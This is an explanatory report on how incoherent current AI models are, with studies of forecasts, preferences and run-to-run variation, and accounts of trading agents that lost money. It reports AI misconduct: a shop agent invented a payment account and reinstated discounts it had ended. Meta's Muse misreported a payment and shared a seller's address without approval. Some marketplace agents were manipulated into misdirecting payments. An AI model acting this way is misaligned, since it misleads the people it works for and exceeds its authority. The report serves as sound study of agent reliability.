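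Training a model to be coherent can also make it less accurate, though in one study this depended heavily on the training method. Dragonevskiy trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to answer factual questions while penalizing it for the profit an opponent on the second rung could make. The model almost stopped giving exploitable answers to a statement and its negation, but two of the four training runs did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. The model had learned to give consistent answers without tracking the truth, for instance by giving everything a probability of 0.5. When Dragonevskiy also rewarded accurate probabilities, the model got 84.8% of factual questions right, compared with 83.2% for one trained only on the task, though two of ten runs still failed the test of stability.

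### When to stop repairing

A repair is worth making only while

**times the conflict will come up × chance the agent acts on it × loss each time > cost of finding it + cost of fixing it + value of anything the repair makes worse**

Suppose a company's purchasing department has 400 rules about what to buy and when, which make 79,800 pairs. One pair in 1,000 conflicts, meaning the company can buy something under one rule and return it under the other. A typical conflict will come up eight times before the company replaces its rules. Staff will act on it half of those times and lose $20 whenever they do, so repairing it in advance would save 8 × 0.5 × $20 = $80. Agreeing on a new rule takes $20 of someone's time and makes nothing else worse.

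If comparing two rules takes 50 cents' worth of a person's time, finding one conflict costs $500 on average. A program might make the same comparison for a tenth of a cent.

| | Finding a conflict | Fixing it | Saving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks | $500 | $20 | $80 | −$440 |
| A program checks | $1 | $20 | $80 | +$59 |
| A person checks, with stakes ten times as high | $500 | $20 | $800 | +$280 |

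Cheaper computation or higher stakes can make the search worthwhile. But cheaper computation doesn't reduce the $20 cost of agreeing on a new rule. Even if finding conflicts were free, the company should leave alone any conflict that will cost it less than $20.

Suppose that one in every million groups of three rules contains a conflict that doesn't appear in any pair. At a tenth of a cent per check, finding one costs $1,000, so the company should stop at pairs. If checks became 100 times cheaper, the cost would fall to $10 and groups of three would be worth checking too. Groups of ten would still be far too expensive to check. There are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ of them, so checking them all would cost $26 million even at a trillionth of a dollar each.

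The company could also wait for a conflict to cause a loss and fix it then. It would lose $20 the first time and spend $20 on the repair, but avoid three further losses on average, saving a net $40 without any search. This works only if someone notices the first loss and the company can survive it. The forest owner in the earlier example can't wait until the day they want to sell the timber to find out whether there is a conflict.

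When prices or circumstances keep changing, the agent also has to decide how often to recheck its choices. Suppose the cereal shopper spends $4 worth of time on each careful comparison, and the amount they waste per week grows by 2 cents every week after it. If they compare every T weeks, the average weekly cost in dollars is 4/T for comparing plus 0.01T for waste. This is lowest when T is 20, at 40 cents a week. If a shopping program made each comparison 100 times cheaper, at 4 cents, it would be best to compare ten times as often, every two weeks, and the weekly cost would fall to 4 cents.

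Cheaper computation helps exploiters as well. Removing the hidden conflict among three purchasing rules was worth only $80 to the company because the conflict came up just eight times, by chance. A supplier whose software found the conflict might trigger it 200 times. If staff still acted on it half the time, the company would lose $2,000, so it would be worth spending $1,000 to find the conflict first.

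## How incoherent are current AI systems, and does it lower their performance?

Current AI models still contradict themselves, some of them badly, even though computers can search for conflicts among beliefs and preferences far more easily than people can. More coherent models also tend to be more accurate, but making a model's answers agree with one another has so far done little to improve them.

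AI researchers use the word "incoherent" for several different faults. A model may give probabilities that can't all be right, such as 60% for rain and 60% for no rain. It may make choices that no single ranking of the options explains. Or it may do different things when someone runs it twice on the same task. A model can have any of these faults without the others. For example, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against a model that gives the same two 60% probabilities on every run.

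### Contradictory forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar used their measure, the profit an opponent can guarantee per dollar staked, to compare 15 language models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. For each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date, they showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns. They divided the next day's return into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. These ranges combine into 14 events, such as "any rise" or "anything but a large fall". Each model estimated the probability of each event in a separate conversation, so it couldn't check its answers against each other.

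An opponent could have made an average of 0.2 cents per dollar from the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 19.9 cents from the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B was about as incoherent as a model that gives 50.2% to a rise and 50.2% to a fall, and Mistral Small 3.2 was about as incoherent as one that gives 70% to each. An opponent could have made 1.1 cents from the contradiction in the earlier example from this study, more than five times the average for GPT-OSS-120B.

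The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The range is narrow partly because hardly anyone can predict the next day's return. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that and gave the same 14 probabilities every day would score about 0.205.

Small contradictions also worsen a Brier score only slightly, because a probability that is wrong by d adds d² to its expected score. The true probabilities are coherent, so at least one of Mistral's 14 answers must typically have been wrong by about 20 percentage points. That adds 0.04 to the score for that event, or about 0.003 to the average over all 14. For GPT-OSS-120B, the corresponding minimum error is typically 0.2 percentage points, which adds only 0.000004 to the score for one event.

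Memorization may explain some of the correlation. The forecasts were for dates between August and December 2025, and several of the models had training data that extended past those dates. A model that had memorized how a stock performed would be both accurate and coherent.

### Coffee, phone batteries and gut feelings

Andrews and Sarkar also tested whether irrelevant remarks would make GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. They added a short note from the person asking for the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most notes made the model significantly more incoherent, and the worst increased the possible profit about tenfold. The most damaging were a remark that the person felt optimistic and a remark that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. Mentioning that a phone battery was at 70% also had an effect.

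A stray number can make a model's probabilities incoherent. Suppose a model gives an event a 40% chance and its opposite 60%, and a stray number then pulls each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The answers become 43% and 61%, which add up to 104%, so an opponent can make 2 cents per dollar.

Useful information could make the model less coherent too. It contradicted itself more when the researchers named the company, and even more when they added a news headline about it. It also did worse when they told it to first count how often past returns had fallen in each range, but better when they gave it the counts.

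Random variation explains little of this model's incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so averaging its answers helped only modestly. But when the researchers asked about all 14 events at once, the contradictions almost disappeared. People who ask one question at a time don't get this benefit, and the number of possible contradictions grows with the number of related questions. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about what two stocks would do on the same day, the possible profit rose by another 0.24 cents per dollar.

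### Does repairing the contradictions improve the forecasts?

In an earlier study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found a link between coherence and accuracy. They applied ten checks to forecasters built from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using questions about real events. One check was whether the chance of two events together equalled the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. The agent with the late train broke this rule.

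Forecasters that contradicted themselves less were generally more accurate. The overall correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the set of questions and how contradictions were scored. For the rule about two events, it was between 0.69 and 0.92. Other checks were much less informative. Forecasters whose probabilities for an event and its opposite came closer to adding up to 100% tended to be more accurate on one set of questions, but had a slight tendency to be less accurate on the other. Even o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed that check more than half the time by at least as much as a forecaster who gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%.

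Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions. It got probabilities from GPT-4o-mini for a question and a related one, such as the opposite question, adjusted them to be consistent, and gave the adjusted answer. This made the forecaster more consistent on the kind of check used for the adjustment, but did not reliably make it more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

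That may seem to conflict with Staffel's result that moving towards the nearest coherent probabilities improves accuracy whatever turns out to be true. But her result is about the whole set of probabilities, and the user asked only one of the questions. Suppose a model gives 90% to rain and 30% to no rain, and the repair changes these to 80% and 20%. If it rains, the squared errors change as follows:

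| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| No rain | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The average improves, but someone who asked only about rain gets a worse forecast.

Removing the contradictions didn't improve the forecasts, which suggests that they weren't the main cause of the errors. Coherence and accuracy seem to go together mostly because they have a common cause. A model that understands an election well will give answers close to the truth, and answers that are all close to the truth must nearly agree with one another. Making the answers consistent afterwards doesn't improve the model's understanding of the election.

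This evidence is limited because the researchers tried only a few repairs on one small model, and none for the rule about two events, which had tracked accuracy best. A forecaster that knows nothing can also pass all the checks they did use by answering 50% to every question. Dragonevskiy's small language model learned to do much the same thing when its training rewarded coherence but not accurate probabilities.

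### Do more capable models have more coherent preferences?

The best-known evidence that current AI systems have coherent preferences comes from Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between two possible states of the world at a time, drawn from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for preference cycles in random sets of three states. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle in 25% of the sets. The rate fell steeply as models became more capable, and dropped below 1% for the largest. A utility function also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices.

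With 500 outcomes, there are nearly 21 million sets of three, so even a 1% rate would mean about 207,000 cycles. A few reversals in the wrong places can put many options in the top cycle, as with the agent that ranks ten options correctly except that it prefers the worst to the best.

These were only stated preferences, because the models didn't receive what they chose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When the models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones again had fewer preference cycles (the correlation between capability and cycle rate was −0.67).

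Part of this pattern comes from a bias towards whichever option is listed first or second. If the order is random, a model that always picks the first option is choosing at random, so it will produce cycles 25% of the time whatever it prefers. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with a strong position bias, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For a set of professional tasks it was only −0.25, which chance could easily explain. They argue that the full results are more representative, because a choice that depends on the order of the options is also incoherent. That is reasonable for predicting how a model will behave, but some of the apparent growth in coherence may just be a decline in position bias.

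Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the claim in *Utility Engineering* more strictly. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 of the original outcomes, from least to most attractive. An invented example would be a range from a drug that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. They had the model compare every version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, and checked whether it ever chose a better version less often than a worse one.

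| Version of GPT-5.4 | Comparisons with no such reversal, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting a model reason before it answered made it more coherent at every size. Size had no consistent effect, since the middle-sized model did best with and without reasoning. The test is strict, because a model fails if it chooses the better version of an option even one time fewer in 20 trials than the worse one. It also compares similar options, whereas the 500 outcomes in the earlier study were mostly very different. Both results could therefore be right, because a capable model may rank a parrot and a change in the law consistently but still be erratic about small differences. People's preference cycles also tend to involve options that are close in value.

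*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) appears to find much less coherence than either study, but it measured something different. Models played a game in which choosing 3 earned the most points but also brought a penalty, such as a loss of computing power or deletion. The researchers varied the penalty's severity from 0 to 10 and checked whether the models' choices changed with it. In a version with a reward, choosing 2 earned the model free time. Only four or five (the paper gives both figures) of the 48 combinations of model and consequence showed what the researchers considered a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed no trade-off.

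A model that always takes the points is coherent, because a utility function that counts only points fits all its choices. Maximizing points was also the goal it was given in the instructions. The 22 combinations with unstable changes from one level of severity to the next are better evidence of incoherence. The study was mainly about whether models care about deletion, and it gives little reason to think they do, but it doesn't measure how often their preferences conflict.

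### Choices that depend on the presentation

Language models can avoid clearly worse investments and still have some cycles in their preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose, without reasoning first, between investments described by their expected return and risk. None of the models preferred an investment with a lower return and a higher risk. Their transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1, where 1 means no cycles, and four models scored 1.

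The models did much worse when the researchers added a third investment that was clearly inferior to one of the original two. The addition should not have affected how strongly a model preferred one of the original two over the other, but it did in every model, often by a lot. Most of the models also clearly favored one position when the two options were identical. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias is harmless, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. They also found that the order of a model's preferences was more stable than their strength, so the third investment would change a choice only when the model was already close to indifferent. By the reasoning about near-rational mistakes, most such changes should cost the investor little.

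Before testing for cycles, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the results to remove the effect of position. A user normally sees only one order. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) show how much combining the orders can hide. They gave five models pairs of moral violations, such as disloyalty and cruelty, and asked which was worse. Each model judged 12 sets of pairs, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders.

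In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the seven moral principles fitted the choices that the model was more likely to make. Coin flips would produce such a ranking in only about one of every 400 sets. But the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time in only eight sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of contradictions, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, the violation that Grok had ranked most serious became its second least serious.

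When Wasson and colleagues averaged all the answers, four of the five models seemed to have a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For three of these models, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. Averaging can create a ranking in the following way:

| | Chance of choosing A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
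| Reversed order | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 65% |

The original order produces a cycle, which disappears when the two orders are averaged. Mazeika and colleagues also combined both orders, so the low rate of cycles they found may describe a model's average tendencies better than the choices any one user would see.

A model might also be inconsistent because it switches between several rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might hit. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Random errors around a single ranking could not explain the pattern of choices, and a mixture of rankings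 often predicted them better. But Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of their 60 sets could have come from any mixture of rankings. Both results can be true, because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without fitting them exactly.

The comparisons of cities and atoms have right answers, so contradictions in them directly limit a model's accuracy. If a model's answers about which of two cities is larger form a cycle among three cities, at least one answer must be wrong. The same kind of cycle in a model's preferences among jokes doesn't imply a mistake.

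### Different results from the same task

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how much of a model's error comes from variation between attempts. They call this share error-incoherence:

**error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)**

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers spread around their average. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100:

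| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 90 half the time, 110 half the time | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 99 half the time, 101 half the time | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The last model is by far the most accurate, but it has the highest possible error-incoherence because all of its small error comes from variation.

The researchers tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning and the number of actions it took, partly because harder tasks take longer. But even on the same question, the attempts that happened to run long varied more than the short ones, though they were about equally accurate.

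In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on all kinds of questions. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, where bias shrank faster than variance. Bias also shrank faster than variance when researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. As size increased, the models' ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to follow a long path to it without drifting.

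The paper takes its name from a hypothesis by one of its authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. He proposed in 2023 that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. In a survey, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. This is weak evidence, since the survey measures only people's impressions. Hägele and colleagues conclude more cautiously from their experiments that greater scale alone is unlikely to remove error-incoherence. They expect advanced AI to fail more often through something like industrial accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

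Error-incoherence and incoherent preferences can occur separately. An agent that goes round the same preference cycle every time has incoherent preferences but no variance. A chess player who wants only to win has coherent preferences but may play a different losing game each time. GPT-OSS-120B is a real example of incoherence with little variance, since its forecasts contradicted one another but hardly ever changed.

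There are also objections to the prediction about accidents, some of which Hägele and colleagues raise themselves. Bias is defined only where there is a known right answer, so they mostly used exam questions and programming tests. They believe that training rewarded roughly the right thing on these tasks. They worry that consistent errors will dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing. And because error-incoherence is a share of total error, it can rise while every kind of error falls. It also doesn't measure harm, and a rare but consistent mistake could do more damage than many random ones.

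### When every run agrees

Variation between runs can be a sign that an answer is wrong. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions (8,000 runs). Each question required finding and combining facts from several documents. Mehta called a model consistent on a question if it used at most two different sequences of actions in the ten runs, and inconsistent if it used four or more.

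| Model | Correct when consistent | Correct when inconsistent | Correct overall, one run | Correct overall, majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 81.5% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 79.6% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 72.2% | 72.3% |

Much of the accuracy gap between questions answered consistently and inconsistently comes from difficulty, since hard questions cause both inconsistency and mistakes. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, consistency still correlated with correctness for three of the models, but the correlation was weak for GPT-5 and Llama and absent for Claude.

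Models that behaved consistently on hard questions were still wrong more often than not. The automatic scoring marked 52 of 61 such cases wrong, but about 30% of those 52 were right answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". That leaves about 36 real failures, or roughly 60% of the 61 cases. A high failure rate was expected, because Mehta defined hard questions as those the models mostly got wrong. But the failures show that a model can repeat the same mistake without any variation that would reveal it.

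Taking the majority answer from three runs removes some of the variation, but, as with the repaired forecasts, it did little for accuracy, which rose by at most two percentage points. Mehta attributes this to early wrong steps, which often lead an agent to the same wrong answer each time. Claude made 61% of its errors on questions where it was consistent, which fits poorly with the prediction that capable models will mostly fail inconsistently. But these tasks took only about five steps, and Hägele and colleagues found that variation grows as tasks get longer.

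Disagreement between runs was more useful for deciding when not to answer. When Claude, GPT-5 and Llama answered only if all three runs agreed, they were right 87% to 88% of the time, 6 to 14 percentage points more often than with a single run. This took three times as much computing and left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. The same rule barely helped Gemini, which was right only 73.4% of the time when its three runs agreed.

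## How have AI agents lost money in real and simulated trade?

AI agents have lost money buying and selling in several recorded cases, but none of the published accounts describes a preference cycle. The agents gave discounts to people who asked, set prices without checking costs, accepted the first offer, or believed false claims. Some of their decisions did contradict one another, and a more coherent agent would have avoided some of the losses.

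### A shop that gave things away

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system, while staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work. The model had instructions to make a profit, but it lost money.

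The steepest fall in the shop's value came from metal cubes. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted them too. The model quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, then sold many of them at a loss.

The model also ignored easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for a cola that employees could take free from the fridge next door, even after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

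Customers talked the model into issuing many discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. If the shop buys something for $8 and prices it at $10, a 25% discount turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. An employee asked why the shop had a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The model announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

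### What made the shop more profitable

A second part of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in December 2025, covers the same business with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. By then the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a loss had become rare.

Anthropic found that making the model follow procedures was one of the most useful changes. Before answering a request for a new product, the model had to research the price and delivery time. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. The inventory system now showed what the shop had paid for each item, and the model could collect payment before placing an order. Better prompts reduced unwise discounts. A second agent took over custom clothing and gifts, and many of its products made a decent profit.

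These changes overlapped, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals, which would have helped the shop even if the model hadn't improved.

The AI manager Anthropic added to impose discipline was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager refused just over 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which could have cancelled the savings. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of the manager, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots.

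The agents were still easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions at 65 cents a pound, and the shop would have owed $60 if the price had risen to 80 cents. They cancelled it when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. Anthropic thinks many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

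### Buying from whoever answers first

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents representing customers deal with AI agents representing businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase is useless to the customer unless it includes everything:

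**utility = value × fit − price**

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. If those items cost $20 on average, a suitable meal for $18 gives a utility of $22. A $15 meal at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating gives a utility of −$15.

When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total utility. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, though the leading commercial models still did better than a simple rule that chose the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored the extras.

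Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results.

Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold, larger than that of any other competitive factor they measured. The advantage was sometimes smaller, as when GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5. With agents like these, a restaurant may gain more from faster replies than from better food or lower prices.

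Taking the first offer costs nothing if all the offers are equally good. But if three suitable restaurants each set a price at random between $16 and $24, the first offer will cost $20 on average and the cheapest $18, so an agent that always takes the first offer overpays by an average of $2 per meal.

The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though Gemini had some trouble with the strongest attempts. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and some attempts led them to send all their payments to the manipulative businesses. Sonnet 4.5 still shopped carelessly in some of the tests, taking the first offer every time.

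### Weaker agents and worse prices

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained with one another for a week without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

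Anthropic ran three more versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each person had an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was only $12. At those rates, someone who sold ten items and bought ten others would end up about $51 worse off with Haiku than with Opus. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. These estimates use only completed deals, so they may overstate the difference if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

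People didn't seem to notice that they had done worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the two mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that chance could explain. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on its prices.

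Some mistakes were easier to spot. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

### Agents with access to real accounts

Reports about agents in wide use are mostly anecdotes, and many describe near misses. Meta's personal agent, Muse, had 3 million downloads by late September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026). It reports that Muse agreed to sell a Toronto man's keyboard, gave the buyer the seller's address and told the buyer he was at home when he wasn't. The buyer left after waiting 20 minutes. The seller said Muse had also accepted low offers without asking him. He later explained, in EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), that a setting had allowed Muse to answer buyers, but he had expected to approve any visit.

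A journalist came close to a larger loss in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a machine-written French summary, says that Muse reported a hotel payment as failed when it had gone through, and that it booked the same stay twice. Hotel staff cancelled one booking, which saved the journalist $408 plus taxes and fees. In another test, the final price of a belt differed by $5 and Muse couldn't explain why, according to *Meta AI助理Muse購物傳超收費用 潛在風險引金融界警惕* (葉, 2026, in Chinese).

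OpenAI's agents, called Dots, have had less opportunity to make such mistakes. When OpenAI introduced a payment system for them in November 2026, it required users to review the items and total and approve each purchase (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). No one seems to have publicly reported a loss caused by a Dot. Users should notice a second snowboard before approving a purchase, but they may miss a price that is $2 too high. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

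Users will usually pay for an agent's mistakes. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* explains that banks treat an agent's purchase as authorized by its owner. According to the article, American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI.

### Would a coherent agent have kept the money?

These agents may have lost money for reasons other than incoherence. An agent with the same beliefs and aims as any one of them, but whose decisions never conflicted, could still lose money because its beliefs were wrong or because it cared about something besides profit.

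| Loss or near miss | Main cause | Would a coherent agent have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling metal cubes below cost | Poor search | Yes, if it knew it was guessing the cost |
| Ignoring $100 for a $15 drink | Poor search | Yes, if it realized the drink might be cheap |
| Giving discounts and free items on request | Excessive compliance | No, if it wanted to please customers that much |
| Ending discounts, then restoring them | Contradiction between decisions | Yes, unless it had learned something new |
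| Cutting discounts but tripling refunds | Contradiction between decisions | Yes, if it cared only about the money |
| Taking the first offer | Poor search | Yes, if it thought a better one might follow |
| Paying manipulative businesses | Credulity | No, if it believed the same claims |
| Selling a bike for $38 instead of $65 | Weak bargaining | No, if it expected no better price |
| Buying a second snowboard | Poor search | No, if it had no reason to ask about the first |
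| Booking one hotel stay twice | Contradiction or false belief | Only if it knew the first booking had succeeded |

Poor search can be a form of incoherence when the agent knows it is uncertain. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks a cube is equally likely to cost $40 or $80, and a customer offers $70. Selling without checking would earn $30 or lose $10, for an average of $10. Checking first and refusing to sell at a loss would raise the average to $15, so a coherent shopkeeper who wanted profit would check if checking cost less than $5. A coherent shopkeeper who was certain the cube cost $40 would see no reason to check.

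The discounts are harder to classify because we don't know the model's goal. Its instructions were to make a profit, but its training may have given it a strong tendency to please people. If it preferred pleasing customers to making money, the discounts were a loss to Anthropic but not by the model's standards. But that preference doesn't easily explain why it ended the discounts and then brought them back.

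Exploiting an agent's bad price doesn't require the agent to have a preference cycle either. Some employees tried to buy gold bars from the shop for less than their market value. They could have profited by selling the bars elsewhere, but to use the shop as a money pump, they would have had to sell the bars back to it at a higher price and then buy them cheaply again. None of these projects tested for cycles, so the agents may have had some that didn't show up in their trades.

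### One weakness in many copies

Anthropic warns that agents that run on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. An exploiter would then need to find a weakness only once to use it against many of them, as with the guitar dealer whose customers all used the same software.

A habit such as taking the first offer is especially easy to exploit in this way, because the exploiter needs only one bad purchase from each agent, not a series of trades in the right order. The developer could protect every user with a single update, but only after someone noticed the loss.
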